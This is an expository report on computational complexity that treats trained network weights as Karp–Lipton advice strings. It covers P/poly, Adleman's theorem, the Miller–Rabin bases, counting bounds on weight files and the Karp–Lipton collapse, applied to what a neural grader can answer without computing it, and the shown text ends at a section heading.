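# Trained Network Weights as Advice Strings: What a Learned Grader Can Know Without Computing It

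## Uniform programs, circuit families and advice strings

A grader is a system that receives a question and a proposed answer and returns a verdict. Many graders are ordinary programs, but more and more of them are trained neural networks: fixed arrangements of arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come out of an automated fitting process run on data. Suppose such a network receives a 300-digit number, together with the claim that the number has a divisor somewhere between 2 and a given 100-digit bound. Nobody has attached the divisor. The network returns "correct", and the claim is in fact true. Perhaps the network worked this out from the digits. Perhaps something already in its weights did most of the job before the question arrived. (Or it guessed, which with two possible verdicts succeeds fairly often.)

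In computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and other resources problems require, an *advice string* is extra information given to a machine before any question arrives, and it depends only on the question's length. Theorists assume that the string is correct, whatever its source, and allow it to contain information that no program could produce. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that the weights of a trained network are advice in roughly this sense. If he is right, a network could return correct verdicts that it had no way of deriving, and reasoning about a grader as though it were an ordinary algorithm would require some care.

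### Programs that handle every length

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for every input. Inputs are strings of bits, and theorists identify the problem with the set $L$ of strings whose answer is yes, which they call a language. The language for the divisor problem above contains the pairs $(N, K)$, written in bits, for which $K$ is smaller than $N$ and some number from 2 to $K$ divides $N$. A grader that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" also solves a decision problem, whose inputs are question-and-answer pairs.

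Complexity theory judges a method by how its number of steps grows with the input length $n$. A method runs in polynomial time if it never takes more than about $n^c$ steps, for some constant $c$. Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps. For factoring an $n$-digit number, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps for the fastest known method and about $2^n$ for the naive method of trying every divisor. The first figure rests on unproved conjectures in number theory. Aaronson compares gaps of this size to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He concedes that the line between polynomial and exponential is crude, since a method that took $1.00000001^n$ steps would beat one that took $n^{10000}$ at any practical input size. The field has kept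 the distinction because it has matched practice well enough.

A uniform algorithm is one finite program that handles inputs of every length. Formally, it is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. Nearly all familiar software is uniform. For example, the same sorting program runs on twenty items and on twenty million. The class P consists of the languages that uniform algorithms decide in polynomial time.

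### Circuits, one for each length

A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram with $n$ input wires, gates that compute AND, OR and NOT, no loops, and one output wire. Its size is the number of its nodes. Because the number of input wires is fixed, a circuit handles inputs of only one length, so deciding a language requires a circuit family $C_0, C_1, C_2, \dots$, with $C_n$ correct on every input of length $n$. Such a family is called nonuniform because $C_{11}$ need not resemble $C_{10}$, and there need not be a program that can generate the circuits.

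If circuit size is unlimited, some circuit family decides every language. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Circuits*, a draft chapter of their complexity textbook, note that size on the order of $n2^n$ is enough, because the circuit for length $n$ can store one bit for each possible input and look up the answer. For inputs of only 100 bits, that table has about $10^{30}$ entries. Theorists therefore restrict attention to families whose size grows polynomially with $n$, and the languages these families decide make up the class P/poly.

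The proof below shows why P/poly contains P. Most theorists doubt that P/poly also contains the hard problems people most want to solve, but the question is open.

### Machines that take advice

Lipton and Karp (1982), in *Turing machines that take advice*, describe the same freedom in terms of programs. Arora and Barak open their chapter with a remark by the pair about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. Satisfiability might have no fast uniform algorithm, and yet for every length $\ell$ there might be a very short program that settles all formulas of that length in $\ell^2$ steps. An outsider who supplied the right program for each length would then make the problem tractable.

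The definition makes this precise. A language $L$ is in P/poly if there are a Turing machine $M$ that runs in polynomial time, a polynomial $p$, and an infinite sequence of strings $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ with $|a_n| \le p(n)$, such that for every input $x$

$$M(x, a_{|x|}) = 1 \iff x \in L.$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of $x$, $M$ is a single uniform program for all lengths, and $a_n$ is the advice for length $n$. The definition requires only that suitable strings exist. Aaronson's *The Karp-Lipton Advice Column* describes the source of the advice as an infinitely wise and benevolent advice columnist who sees only the length of each letter. Her replies must be of polynomial size, so she cannot list the answers for every input of that length.

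This definition of P/poly and the one by circuits pick out the same languages, and both halves of the proof are short.

Suppose $L$ has a polynomial-size circuit family. The advice string $a_n$ can then be a numbered list of the gates of $C_n$, giving each gate's type and the gates that feed it. This list has polynomial length. The machine $M$ reads it, evaluates the gates in order, and reports the value on the output wire. $M$ is a general-purpose circuit evaluator, and everything specific to $L$ is in the advice.

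From advice to circuits: suppose $M$ decides $L$ with advice $a_n$ in $t$ steps. Write out the whole run as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each square of tape. Each cell records the symbol on its square and, if the machine is currently reading that square, the machine's internal state. The content of a cell depends on only three cells in the row above, those of its own square and its two neighbours, so a constant number of gates can compute it. University of Waterloo's *Non-Uniform Computation* gives the resulting count: a run of $t$ steps over $s$ squares needs on the order of $s \cdot t$ gates, which is polynomial if $t$ is, since a machine cannot visit more new squares than it takes steps. The first row of the grid holds $x$ and $a_n$. The bits of $x$ remain live input wires. The bits of $a_n$ are the same for every $x$ of that length, so whoever builds the circuit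 sets them permanently, a move that Arora and Barak call "hardwiring". What is left is a polynomial-size circuit for length $n$. (With empty advice, the same construction shows that P lies inside P/poly.)

We can therefore describe a trained neural network as a circuit with its weights built in or, equivalently, as a short general program that loads a large file of weights and applies them to any input.

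### One bit that no program can supply

Unary languages, which contain only strings of ones, show the power of advice clearly. There is exactly one string of ones of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to record whether that string is in the language.

Any whole number $n$, written in binary, can encode a computer program together with an input for it. Let the string of $n$ ones belong to the language UHALT if the program that $n$ encodes eventually stops when run on its input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide in general whether programs stop, so no program can decide UHALT. MIT's *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, a handout for a cryptography course, shows that one bit of advice per input length is enough to decide it. Let $a_n = 1$ if the program encoded by $n$ stops, and $a_n = 0$ if it runs forever. On input $x$, the machine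 outputs $a_{|x|}$ if $x$ consists entirely of ones, and 0 otherwise.

This machine is right on every input and runs in linear time. It only checks that the input is all ones and copies one bit of its advice, without examining the program it reports on. The MIT handout gives a counting argument that this case is typical. Programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many of them, but there are uncountably many infinite advice sequences. Most advice sequences therefore have no program that prints them.

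The uncomputability in this example does not carry over directly to real systems. The correct bit for any single input length is either 0 or 1, so some very short program outputs it. Only the infinite sequence of bits is uncomputable, and a physical network only ever receives inputs of finitely many lengths. Even at a single length, though, a wrong bit would be a practical problem, because the machine would return the wrong verdict and its run would otherwise look the same.

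### Witnesses and hard-coded constants

Two other kinds of extra information are easy to confuse with advice, and graders use both.

A witness is a proof supplied for one particular input. In the divisor problem, the divisor itself is a witness: anyone who receives it can do one division and see that the claim holds, without trusting whoever sent it. NP is the class of languages whose yes-instances all have short witnesses that a polynomial-time machine can check. Bun (2023), in *Karp-Lipton, Circuit Lower Bounds, Restricted Circuit Classes*, locates the difference from advice in the order of the quantifiers, the logical phrases "there exists" and "for all":

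$$\text{advice:}\quad \exists \{a_n\}\ \forall x \quad \big(x \in L \iff M(x, a_{|x|}) = 1\big)$$

$$\text{witness:}\quad \forall x \quad \big(x \in L \iff \exists w\ M(x, w) = 1\big)$$

An advice string is fixed before the input and has to work for all $2^n$ inputs of length $n$, whereas a witness can be chosen to fit the input. Bun notes that advice compensates for this restriction by helping with no-instances as much as with yes-instances, while a witness certifies only membership. For example, a single divisor can show that a number has a divisor below the bound, but no single divisor can show that it has none. The definition also assumes that the advice $a_n$ is right, whereas a witness has to be checked.

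This distinction determines what a grader's correct verdict is evidence of. If the proposed answer comes with a full derivation and the grader checks each line, the derivation is a witness, and the grader needs no stored information beyond the rules of checking. With a bare answer, like the claim about the 300-digit number, the grader has only its own computation and whatever its weights contain. Nobody knows whether polynomial-length advice exists for the divisor problem.

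A hard-coded constant is one fixed string used for inputs of every length, such as the first thousand digits of π or a table of opening moves in chess. Adding a constant of any length leaves an algorithm uniform, because the programmer can write the constant into the source code and still have one finite program. Even a list of correct advice strings for all input lengths up to a million would be a constant, because the list is finite.

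Advice takes a machine beyond uniform computation when it varies with $n$ in a way no program can compute, even if it is only one bit long. The advice for UHALT never exceeds one bit, yet it settles an undecidable problem. A footnote in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) claims roughly that advice of bounded length can go into the program and adds no power. That is true of a single string that serves every length, but it can fail when the advice changes with the length, as it does for UHALT.

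### Weights in the place of advice

For decades, complexity theorists treated nonuniformity as a nuisance that got in the way of proofs and seldom helped anyone compute anything. Fortnow described his change of mind in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, writing that after training "the learned weights become the nonuniform circuits". The 2026 paper develops this idea.

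| In the advice model | In a trained network | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The polynomial-time machine $M$ | The forward pass, the fixed arithmetic that turns an input and the weights into an output | A single pass is shallow; long computations need many passes |
| The advice string $a_n$ | The weights | Advice is correct by definition, weights are merely fitted |
| The input length $n$ | The size of the input, up to the longest the network accepts | One set of weights serves all lengths |
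| Whoever writes the advice, with unlimited powers | Training | Training is itself a program, with finite data and a finite budget |

The top row is the least troublesome. Current large networks have about a hundred layers, so one pass cannot carry out a long sequential computation. But Fortnow observes that a network that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can work much like a Turing machine, and that some networks can also write and run code. Either method gives polynomial depth.

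Fortnow estimates that a leading model has about a trillion weights and accepts about a million tokens (word fragments). A trillion is the square of a million, and he places the number of weights somewhere between the square and the cube of the input length, "like polynomial advice". The exact exponent depends on the units. If a token carries about 28 bits (his three to four bytes) and a weight is a 16-bit number, the exponent is somewhat less than two when both sizes are measured in bits. A more serious problem is that any single pair of numbers fits some polynomial. "Polynomial" describes how one quantity grows with another, and a single model shows no growth. Fortnow warns about talk of nonuniformity at a fixed length, and a reader of the 2025 post raised a related doubt, unsure how the number of weights has scaled with the length of input a model accepts. The reply conceded that asymptotic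 theory is hard to match with real systems.

His better argument concerns the division of labour between training and answering. Training takes months and runs over hundreds of trillions of tokens, while answering a question takes seconds, or minutes for a model that reasons at length. Repeating the training for each question would be impractical. Advice serves much the same purpose as training, since it lets work be done once, in advance, and reused on every later input. A Computational Complexity (2026) post describes the weights as holding a compressed view of the training data and the extra computation needed to process it. Twenty years earlier, Arora and Barak had imagined a similar arrangement, in which a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would search for one small circuit able to solve satisfiability problems with up to 100,000 variables, and then build it into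 chips.

The correspondence is weakest in the last row, because the theory sets no limits on how the advice is produced, while training has many. Fortnow grants that it would be a stretch to call training time exponential in the input length, and that the learning process is typically uniform even if its product is not. Köbler and Thierauf's *Complexity-Restricted Advice Functions* studies advice that must itself be computable within set limits, and the resulting classes are smaller than those Karp and Lipton defined. If a uniform program writes the weights from data that uniform programs could also generate, then the weights save time but contain nothing that uniform programs could not compute in principle. Data from the physical world, or from human mathematicians, might be different, which is one reason the question is not trivial.

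*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) compares advice with the inherited knowledge, norms and records that human organisations draw on, but does not equate them, because theorists define advice as optimal and culture can be wrong. It argues that random or untrustworthy advice is the closer model. The same reservation applies at least as strongly to weights, since fitting rewards low error on the training examples and guarantees nothing about other inputs.

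### When a grader knows an answer

In this report, a grader *knows* the answers to a set of questions if it returns correct verdicts on nearly all of them, in far fewer steps than the best known method would need from scratch. This definition does not depend on settling what knowledge is. It requires nearly all the verdicts to be correct because a single correct one could be a guess.

Only steps taken after the question arrives count. Cryptographers already reason this way. In their standard case, given in the MIT handout, the problem is to recover $x$ from $g^x$, where $g$ is a fixed element of a fixed group, a mathematical system in which one can multiply. An attacker may spend enormous effort on that one group and then solve each new instance quickly. Such an attacker knows the answers in the working sense, despite the earlier effort. By the same measure, a lookup table knows its entries,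 which some philosophers would reject.

Tokens are the obvious unit for counting a language model's steps, but token counts tracked classical worst-case time poorly in *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The study gave five models twelve list problems, from sorting to the NP-hard subset-sum problem (does some selection from a list of numbers add up to a target?), with lists of 10 to 100 items and 32 instances at each size. The rank correlation between the problems' token use and their worst-case time was between 0.008 and 0.213 for the five models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting, which is easy for a conventional program, than on subset sum.

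Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting demands long outputs in which errors spread, while search problems can often be solved by quickly checking a few plausible candidates. The second point is the concern here, because a model that answers a "hard" problem briefly may have nothing special stored, and the instances may just be easy. The model therefore has to be compared with the best known method on the same questions, not with a worst-case bound.

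A token count also leaves out a great deal of arithmetic. A network with a trillion weights that uses each of them once per token performs about $10^{12}$, or roughly $2^{40}$, multiplications per token. In principle that is enough to try every combination of forty yes-or-no unknowns, if checking a combination took one operation. A large network can therefore carry out a search while producing a short answer, and for small problems "far fewer steps" may be false.

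One gap remains under every way of counting. If a grader beats the best known method, its weights might contain stored results or encode a general algorithm that nobody has yet written down. The working sense treats these cases alike, but stored results would make the weights resemble advice, while an undiscovered algorithm would make the grader a good but ordinary uniform program.

The correspondence holds only if networks with suitable weights match machines with advice, even though a single weight file serves every input length, and this has to be proved. Training raises a separate difficulty, because suitable weights can exist that no fitting process can reach. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proves that a training set can carry any advice string of polynomial length, but the construction encodes the string in the choice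 of examples, so whoever chooses them must already have the string. Even if networks can hold good advice and training can put it there, real graders might still work in some other way, and we can find out only through experiments on particular graders.

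## Theorems on what advice can and cannot add

An advice string of $2^n$ bits can decide any language on inputs of length $n$ by serving as a lookup table, but the table doubles in size with each added input bit. The theorems that matter therefore concern advice far shorter than the table.

An easy way to shorten a table is to keep only the exceptions. A language is *sparse* if, for some polynomial $p$, it has at most $p(n)$ strings of each length $n$. Every sparse language is in P/poly, which Arora and Barak (2007) set as an exercise in *Computational Complexity*, a later draft of their textbook. The advice $a_n$ lists the members of length $n$, which takes at most $n \cdot p(n)$ bits, and the machine accepts exactly the inputs on the list. A file of $10^{11}$ bits could list a hundred million true claims of 1,000 bits each (about 125 characters). A grader built this way would reject every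 true claim missing from its list, so it suits only subjects with few true claims, or few that anyone will ever submit.

A polynomial-time program with access to a sparse set can do everything that polynomial advice allows. Given a language in P/poly with advice strings $a_n$, we can build a set $S$ that has an entry for the pair $(n, i)$ whenever the $i$-th bit of $a_n$ is 1. Padding each entry to length about $n$ makes $S$ sparse. A polynomial-time program can then look up $a_n$ in $S$ bit by bit and use it to decide the language.

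Weights differ from advice in that a single weight file serves inputs of all lengths. For polynomial advice this makes no difference. Balcázar and Hermo (1997), in *The Structure of Logarithmic Advice Complexity Classes*, join the strings for lengths 1 to $n$ into one string that is still polynomially long and serves every input of up to $n$ bits. Joining fails for logarithmic advice, because $n$ strings of about $\log n$ bits total about $n \log n$ bits. They show that if one logarithmic string has to serve all lengths up to $n$, the resulting class is strictly smaller.

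### Replacing coin flips with one fixed string

A language is in BPP if some polynomial-time algorithm, given any input $x$ and a string of random bits, correctly decides whether $x$ is in the language with probability at least 3/4 over the random bits. Any constant above 1/2 gives the same class. Every language in BPP has polynomial-size circuits, so advice can replace the random bits. Leonard Adleman proved the first version of this theorem in 1978.

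The proof first makes errors very rare. Lyuu (2009), in *BPP's Circuit Complexity*, runs the algorithm $m = 12(n+1)$ times on the same input with fresh random bits and takes the majority verdict. On average a quarter of the runs or fewer go wrong, and the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate of how far a sum of independent coin flips strays from its average, limits the chance that half of them do:

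$$\Pr[\text{majority wrong on } x] \le e^{-m/12} = e^{-(n+1)} < 2^{-(n+1)}.$$

Now treat all the random bits of all $m$ runs as one long string $R$. For any particular $x$, fewer than one in $2^{n+1}$ of the possible strings $R$ lead to a wrong verdict. There are $2^n$ inputs of length $n$. Even if no two inputs shared a bad string, the strings that are bad for at least one input would make up a fraction smaller than

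$$2^n \cdot 2^{-(n+1)} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So more than half of all strings $R$ give the right verdict on every input of length $n$ at once. Any one of them can serve as the advice string $a_n$. If a single run uses $p(n)$ random bits, the advice has length $12(n+1)\,p(n)$, which is polynomial.

In Adleman's theorem, an advice string chosen at random works more often than not, but the obvious way to confirm that a particular string works is to try it on all $2^n$ inputs. Lyuu notes that nobody knows how to generate the circuits efficiently, and that an efficient construction would make P equal to BPP, which his slides call unlikely. Most complexity theorists now expect the two classes to be equal. The advice adds little, because the machine could have reached nearly all of the same verdicts by flipping coins, and the fixed string just removes the remaining chance of error.

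### The bases that make a primality test exact

For one well-known algorithm, mathematicians have gone and computed the fixed string. The Miller–Rabin test decides whether an odd number $N$ is prime. Write $N - 1 = 2^s d$ with $d$ odd, and choose a base $a$ that shares no factor with $N$. If $N$ is prime, then either

$$a^d \equiv 1 \pmod N \qquad\text{or}\qquad a^{2^k d} \equiv -1 \pmod N \ \text{ for some } 0 \le k < s.$$

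If neither holds, $N$ is composite and $a$ is a witness to this. A composite number that satisfies the condition is a *strong pseudoprime* to base $a$. An older test uses only Fermat's little theorem, and some composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass it for every base that shares no factor with them. Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, point out that no composite is a strong pseudoprime to all bases, and that the Miller–Rabin test relies on this fact. At least three quarters of the possible bases are witnesses for any given odd composite, so the probability that twenty random bases all miss it is at most $4^{-20}$, about one in a trillion.

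Adleman's argument then promises, for each length, a fixed list of bases that contains a witness against every composite of that length. For numbers of 61 bits the counting gives a list of about 31 bases. The real requirement is smaller. Let $\psi_m$ be the smallest composite that passes the test for each of the first $m$ primes used as bases. Jiang and Deng (2012), in *Strong pseudoprimes to the first 9 prime bases*, proved a conjecture of Zhang that

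$$\psi_9 = \psi_{10} = \psi_{11} = 3825123056546413051.$$

A program that tries only the bases 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 is therefore right about every odd number below roughly $3.8 \times 10^{18}$, which includes everything up to 61 bits. The bound is a composite number that the program calls prime. That number also passes for 29 and 31, so adding those two bases does not raise the bound. Past the bound the program runs as before, and its output does not indicate that the guarantee no longer holds.

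Finding the bounds takes far more computation than using them. Testing a number below Jiang and Deng's bound takes nine modular exponentiations. Sorenson and Webster, who extended the sequence to $\psi_{12}$ and $\psi_{13}$, give an algorithm that lists all strong pseudoprimes to the first $m$ prime bases up to $B$ in at most $B^{2/3 + o(1)}$ steps, under a heuristic assumption. If we ignore the $o(1)$, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ steps at Jiang and Deng's bound and about $6 \times 10^{24}$ for numbers with twice as many digits.

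This example is an imperfect model for weights for two reasons. The nine primes work only for a finite range of inputs, so they are a hard-coded constant rather than advice. Mathematicians have also had a uniform polynomial-time primality test since 2002, so the list only makes testing faster.

### How many functions a weight file can select

A decision problem restricted to inputs of $n$ bits is a choice of yes or no for each of $2^n$ inputs, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such problems. Circuits of moderate size are far scarcer, as Claude Shannon observed in 1949. Arora and Barak count at most $s^{3s}$ circuits of size $s$, because describing a node takes little more than the names of the one or two nodes that feed it. Set $s = 2^n/(10n)$. Then $\log_2 s < n$, and the number of circuits is below

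$$2^{3sn} = 2^{0.3 \cdot 2^n},$$

which is a vanishing fraction of $2^{2^n}$. So almost every function on $n$ bits needs more than $2^n/(10n)$ gates. Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, states a sharper form, in which all but a small fraction of functions need about $2^n/n$. The lookup-table circuit is larger than this by a factor of only about $n^2$, so for a typical function no circuit does much better than the table.

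The argument gives no example of a hard function. When Arora and Barak wrote, the best proven lower bound on circuit size for a problem in NP was $5n$ gates, only a constant factor more than a circuit needs to read its whole input.

A fixed network architecture is a fixed reader $M$ of its weights. With $b$ bits of weights, there are $2^b$ possible weight files, and each gives one function $x \mapsto M(x, a)$. The reader can therefore compute at most $2^b$ different functions, however long it runs. To be able to match every possible table of $2^n$ verdicts, it needs $b \ge 2^n$. *Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the same pigeonhole argument to show that some strings have no short description, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter programs. Whatever encoding a given reader uses, at most one table in 1,024 fits into a file ten bits shorter than the table.

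A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies $1.12 \times 10^{11}$ bits. There are $2^{36} \approx 6.87 \times 10^{10}$ questions of 36 bits, which is about four and a half characters of plain text, so the file has room for a one-bit verdict on each. There are $2^{37} \approx 1.37 \times 10^{11}$ questions of 37 bits, and for most ways of assigning verdicts to these, no setting of the weights reproduces every verdict.

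A grader may not need every verdict to be right, though, and under the working sense of knowing an answer, nearly all will do. The count extends to this case. Let $N = 2^n$ be the number of questions, and allow errors on a fraction $\delta$ of them, with $\delta$ below one half. One weight file then serves for every table that differs from its own function in at most $\delta N$ places. There are about $2^{H(\delta)N}$ of those, where $H(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$ is the binary entropy. To cover all $2^N$ tables, the reader needs

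$$b \ge (1 - H(\delta))\,N$$

up to lower-order terms. For the 7-billion-weight file this gives the following ceilings.

| Question length | Number of questions | Bits of weights per question | Highest accuracy the count allows on a patternless table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 bits | $6.87 \times 10^{10}$ | 1.63 | 100% |
| 37 bits | $1.37 \times 10^{11}$ | 0.81 | 97% |
| 38 bits | $2.75 \times 10^{11}$ | 0.41 | 86% |
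| 40 bits | $1.10 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.10 | 69% |
| 50 bits | $1.13 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.0001 | 50.6% |

For 50-bit questions, the weights barely improve on the 50% that guessing gets if the table has no patterns. Measurements of trained networks put usable storage well below 16 bits per weight, which shifts the whole decline to shorter questions. The ceiling does not apply to subjects with regularities. The multiplication table for 100-digit numbers has far more than $2^{37}$ entries, but a program of a few lines generates all of it. If a network of this size correctly answers nearly all questions of ordinary length in some subject, it cannot be doing so by storing a complete table in its weights. Either the subject has structure that the weights capture, or the questions people actually ask come from a small set.

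### Finding an assignment with a satisfiability circuit

Counting arguments settle what happens with typical functions, but people want graders for proofs, schedules and designs, and many such problems are in NP. No one has proved that polynomial advice can't make all of NP easy, but Karp and Lipton showed that if it did, this would have a consequence most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Their proof uses a property of satisfiability (SAT) called self-reduction.

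Suppose someone supplies a circuit and claims that it decides SAT for formulas of length $n$. If the claim is true, running the circuit repeatedly produces a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable formula of that length, even though each run outputs only yes or no. The procedure first runs the circuit on a formula $\varphi$ with variables $x_1, \dots, x_v$, and stops if the output is no. Otherwise it substitutes "true" for $x_1$, simplifies, pads the result back to length $n$, and runs the circuit again. If the output is yes, it keeps that value; if no, it sets $x_1$ to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable. After $v + 1$ runs every variable has a value, and evaluating $\varphi$ shows whether the assignment satisfies it.

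A correct circuit for satisfiability outputs yes on $\varphi = (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land \lnot x_3$. Setting $x_1$ to true reduces the formula to $x_3 \land \lnot x_3$, and the circuit outputs no, so $x_1$ must be false. This leaves $x_2 \land \lnot x_3$. Setting $x_2$ to true gives yes, so $x_2$ can stay true. Setting $x_3$ to true then gives no, so $x_3$ must be false. The resulting assignment, false, true, false, satisfies all three clauses.

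The final evaluation does not depend on trusting the circuit. A faulty circuit may steer the procedure to a useless assignment, but it cannot make a useless assignment satisfy the formula. This protection covers only one kind of error. If the circuit wrongly outputs no on a satisfiable formula at the start, the procedure stops and nothing exposes the mistake. (The same procedure can serve as a partial test of a trained grader.)

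We can also carry out the procedure with a single larger circuit $D$, which takes a formula and outputs an assignment. $D$ chains together $v + 1$ copies of the original circuit, with extra gates to do the substitutions. If the original circuit has polynomial size, so does $D$.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

A satisfiability question has the form "there exists $v$ such that $\varphi(v)$ holds". Some natural questions need more than one quantifier. For example, a circuit $C$ is the smallest for its function if for every smaller circuit $C'$ there exists an input on which $C$ and $C'$ disagree. Problems of the form "for all $u$ there exists $v$", with a polynomial-time condition inside and strings of polynomial length, make up the class $\Pi_2$. Those of the form "there exists $w$ such that for all $u$" make up $\Sigma_2$. The polynomial hierarchy (PH) allows any fixed number of alternations,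 and theorists believe that each extra alternation adds new problems. If two quantifiers were enough for every problem in PH, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

Lipton (2010) states in *a problem with proving problems are hard* that if SAT has polynomial-size circuits, then PH collapses to $\Sigma_2$.

Assume that NP lies in P/poly, so that SAT has polynomial-size circuits. By self-reduction there are also polynomial-size circuits $D$ that find satisfying assignments. Take any statement in $\Pi_2$:

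$$\forall u\ \exists v\ \ \varphi(u, v) = 1.$$

For each fixed $u$, the part that begins with "there exists $v$" is a satisfiability question about the formula that results from substituting $u$ into $\varphi$. If the whole statement is true, then one circuit $D$ finds a suitable $v$ for every $u$. It follows that

$$\exists D\ \forall u\ \ \varphi(u, D(\varphi, u)) = 1.$$

The converse also holds. If some circuit $D$, genuine or not, maps every $u$ to a $v$ that satisfies $\varphi(u, v)$, then such a $v$ always exists and the original statement is true. The two statements are therefore equivalent. The second is in $\Sigma_2$ because its existential quantifier comes first, a polynomial-size $D$ has a description of polynomial length, and evaluating $D$ takes polynomial time. Hence $\Pi_2 \subseteq \Sigma_2$.

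Longer statements shrink one quantifier at a time. In $\exists x\, \forall u\, \exists v$, the last two quantifiers become $\exists D\, \forall u$. This gives $\exists x\, \exists D\, \forall u$, where the two adjacent existential quantifiers merge into one. Repeating this reduces any fixed number of alternating quantifiers to two.

Self-reduction brings the collapse down to the second level. Karp and Lipton's original version reached only the third, and Arora and Barak credit Michael Sipser with the improvement. A lecture by Sudan and Baca (2005), in *Advanced Complexity Theory*, proves the weaker form, starting from the observation that a formula with three quantifiers can express that a circuit decides SAT correctly: there is a circuit $C$ such that for every formula on which $C$ outputs no, every assignment fails, and for every formula on which it outputs yes, some assignment succeeds.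 The third quantifier, "some assignment", is no longer needed once the circuit itself produces the assignment.

The lecture also explains why advice might have trouble with NP even though it can settle undecidable problems. If correct advice for SAT exists, a short logical formula picks out the strings that work, so a machine with a couple of quantifiers can guess the advice and check it. The advice for UHALT has no such description. The question behind this family of results, as posed on a Weizmann Institute page recommending an exposition by Roei Tell, is whether small circuits for a hard problem, one for each length, can be turned into a single efficient algorithm for all lengths. Karp and Lipton's answer is a qualified yes, since the single algorithm needs two quantifiers.

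Lipton mentions an improvement by Jin-Yi Cai, who brought the collapse down to $S_2^p$, a class inside the second level. This follows from the proof above, because if the $\Pi_2$ statement is true, one circuit $D$ works for every $u$, and if it is false, there is a single $u$ for which every circuit fails.

The theorem also leads to an unconditional limit on advice. Ravi Kannan proved that for every fixed exponent $k$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains a problem that circuits of size $n^k$ cannot solve. *Relations and Equivalences Between Circuit Lower Bounds and Karp-Lipton Theorems* sets out the general method, which has two cases. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, then SAT is the required problem. If it has them, the hierarchy collapses to its second level, which must then contain the required problem, because for each $k$ the hierarchy is known to contain some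 function without circuits of size $n^k$. Fortnow put the number of weights in a leading model between the square and the cube of the input length, so the theorem with $k = 4$ applies to any family of networks that grows at that rate and answers in a single pass. However, the hard problem may change with $k$ and may not be in NP.

### When the advice is only logarithmic

The conclusion is stronger if the advice is very short. P/log is the class of languages that a polynomial-time machine can decide with at most $c \log n$ bits of advice, for some constant $c$. It contains undecidable languages, since UHALT needs only one bit, but if SAT is in P/log, then P = NP. Harvey Mudd College's *Complexity Theory* (2012) assigns the proof as homework, and the University of Amsterdam's *Computational Complexity* (2023) gives the main hint, which is to try every possible advice string.

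There are fewer than $2n^c$ strings of at most $c \log n$ bits. Suppose $M$ decides SAT with the help of one of them, but we don't know which. Given a formula $\varphi$ of length $n$, we try each string $a$ by carrying out the self-reduction with $M(\cdot, a)$ in place of the circuit, padding every simplified formula to length $n$ so that the same advice still applies. We then check whether the resulting assignment satisfies $\varphi$. We accept if any of these assignments does and reject otherwise.

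If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, the right advice string leads to a satisfying assignment. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the evaluation, whatever the advice. The procedure takes polynomial time and uses no advice, so SAT is in P and P = NP.

For $c = 2$ and formulas of 1,000 bits, there are about a million strings of full length to try, which is feasible. For the 7-billion-weight model there would be $2^{1.12 \times 10^{11}}$, so this argument doesn't apply to weight files of realistic size. It does show that, unless P = NP, any advice string that lets a polynomial-time program solve NP-complete problems must grow faster than logarithmically with the length of the input.

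Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, sharpen this to individual questions. A special-case program for an input $x$ must decide $x$ correctly within a time limit. On other inputs it may return "don't know" but never a wrong verdict. A language is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, programs of constant size suffice for all $x$. If P ≠ NP, then for every NP-hard language, every polynomial time limit and every constant $c$, infinitely many inputs $x$ need a special-case program longer than $c \log |x|$, even though that program may return "don't know" on every other input.

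### Assumptions, averages and certificates

Adleman's theorem, the counting bounds and Kannan's theorem hold unconditionally, but the results about SAT are conditional. The P/log theorem rules out logarithmic advice if P ≠ NP. Karp and Lipton's theorem rules out polynomial advice if the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is a stronger assumption because P = NP would collapse the whole hierarchy to P. Few theorists doubt either assumption, but nobody has proved them. Several theorems about language models assume that NP is not in P/poly, so they are conditional too.

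The theorems about SAT are also worst-case and asymptotic. Neither rules out a small circuit that decides 99% of the formulas drawn from some stated distribution, or one that handles every formula up to some fixed length. A grader that sees mostly easy questions, or questions of bounded size, may therefore never encounter the inputs on which the theorems guarantee failure.

Finally, the SAT results concern claims made without evidence. A grader that receives a satisfying assignment needs no advice to check it. The claim "unsatisfiable" is harder to support with evidence. The obvious certificate is a record that all $2^v$ assignments fail. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that a polynomial-time machine could check, the hierarchy would collapse even further, to its first level.

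## Theorems on neural networks whose weights hold advice

Karp and Lipton's machine keeps its program and its advice separate, but a neural network must store any advice in the same weights that make it run. A network of fixed size must also hold a different advice string for every input length and pick out the right one. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) proved that this is possible if one of the weights is a real number with infinitely many digits. Later work has measured how much those digits contribute and disputed whether any physical network could have them.

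### Advice in the digits of one weight

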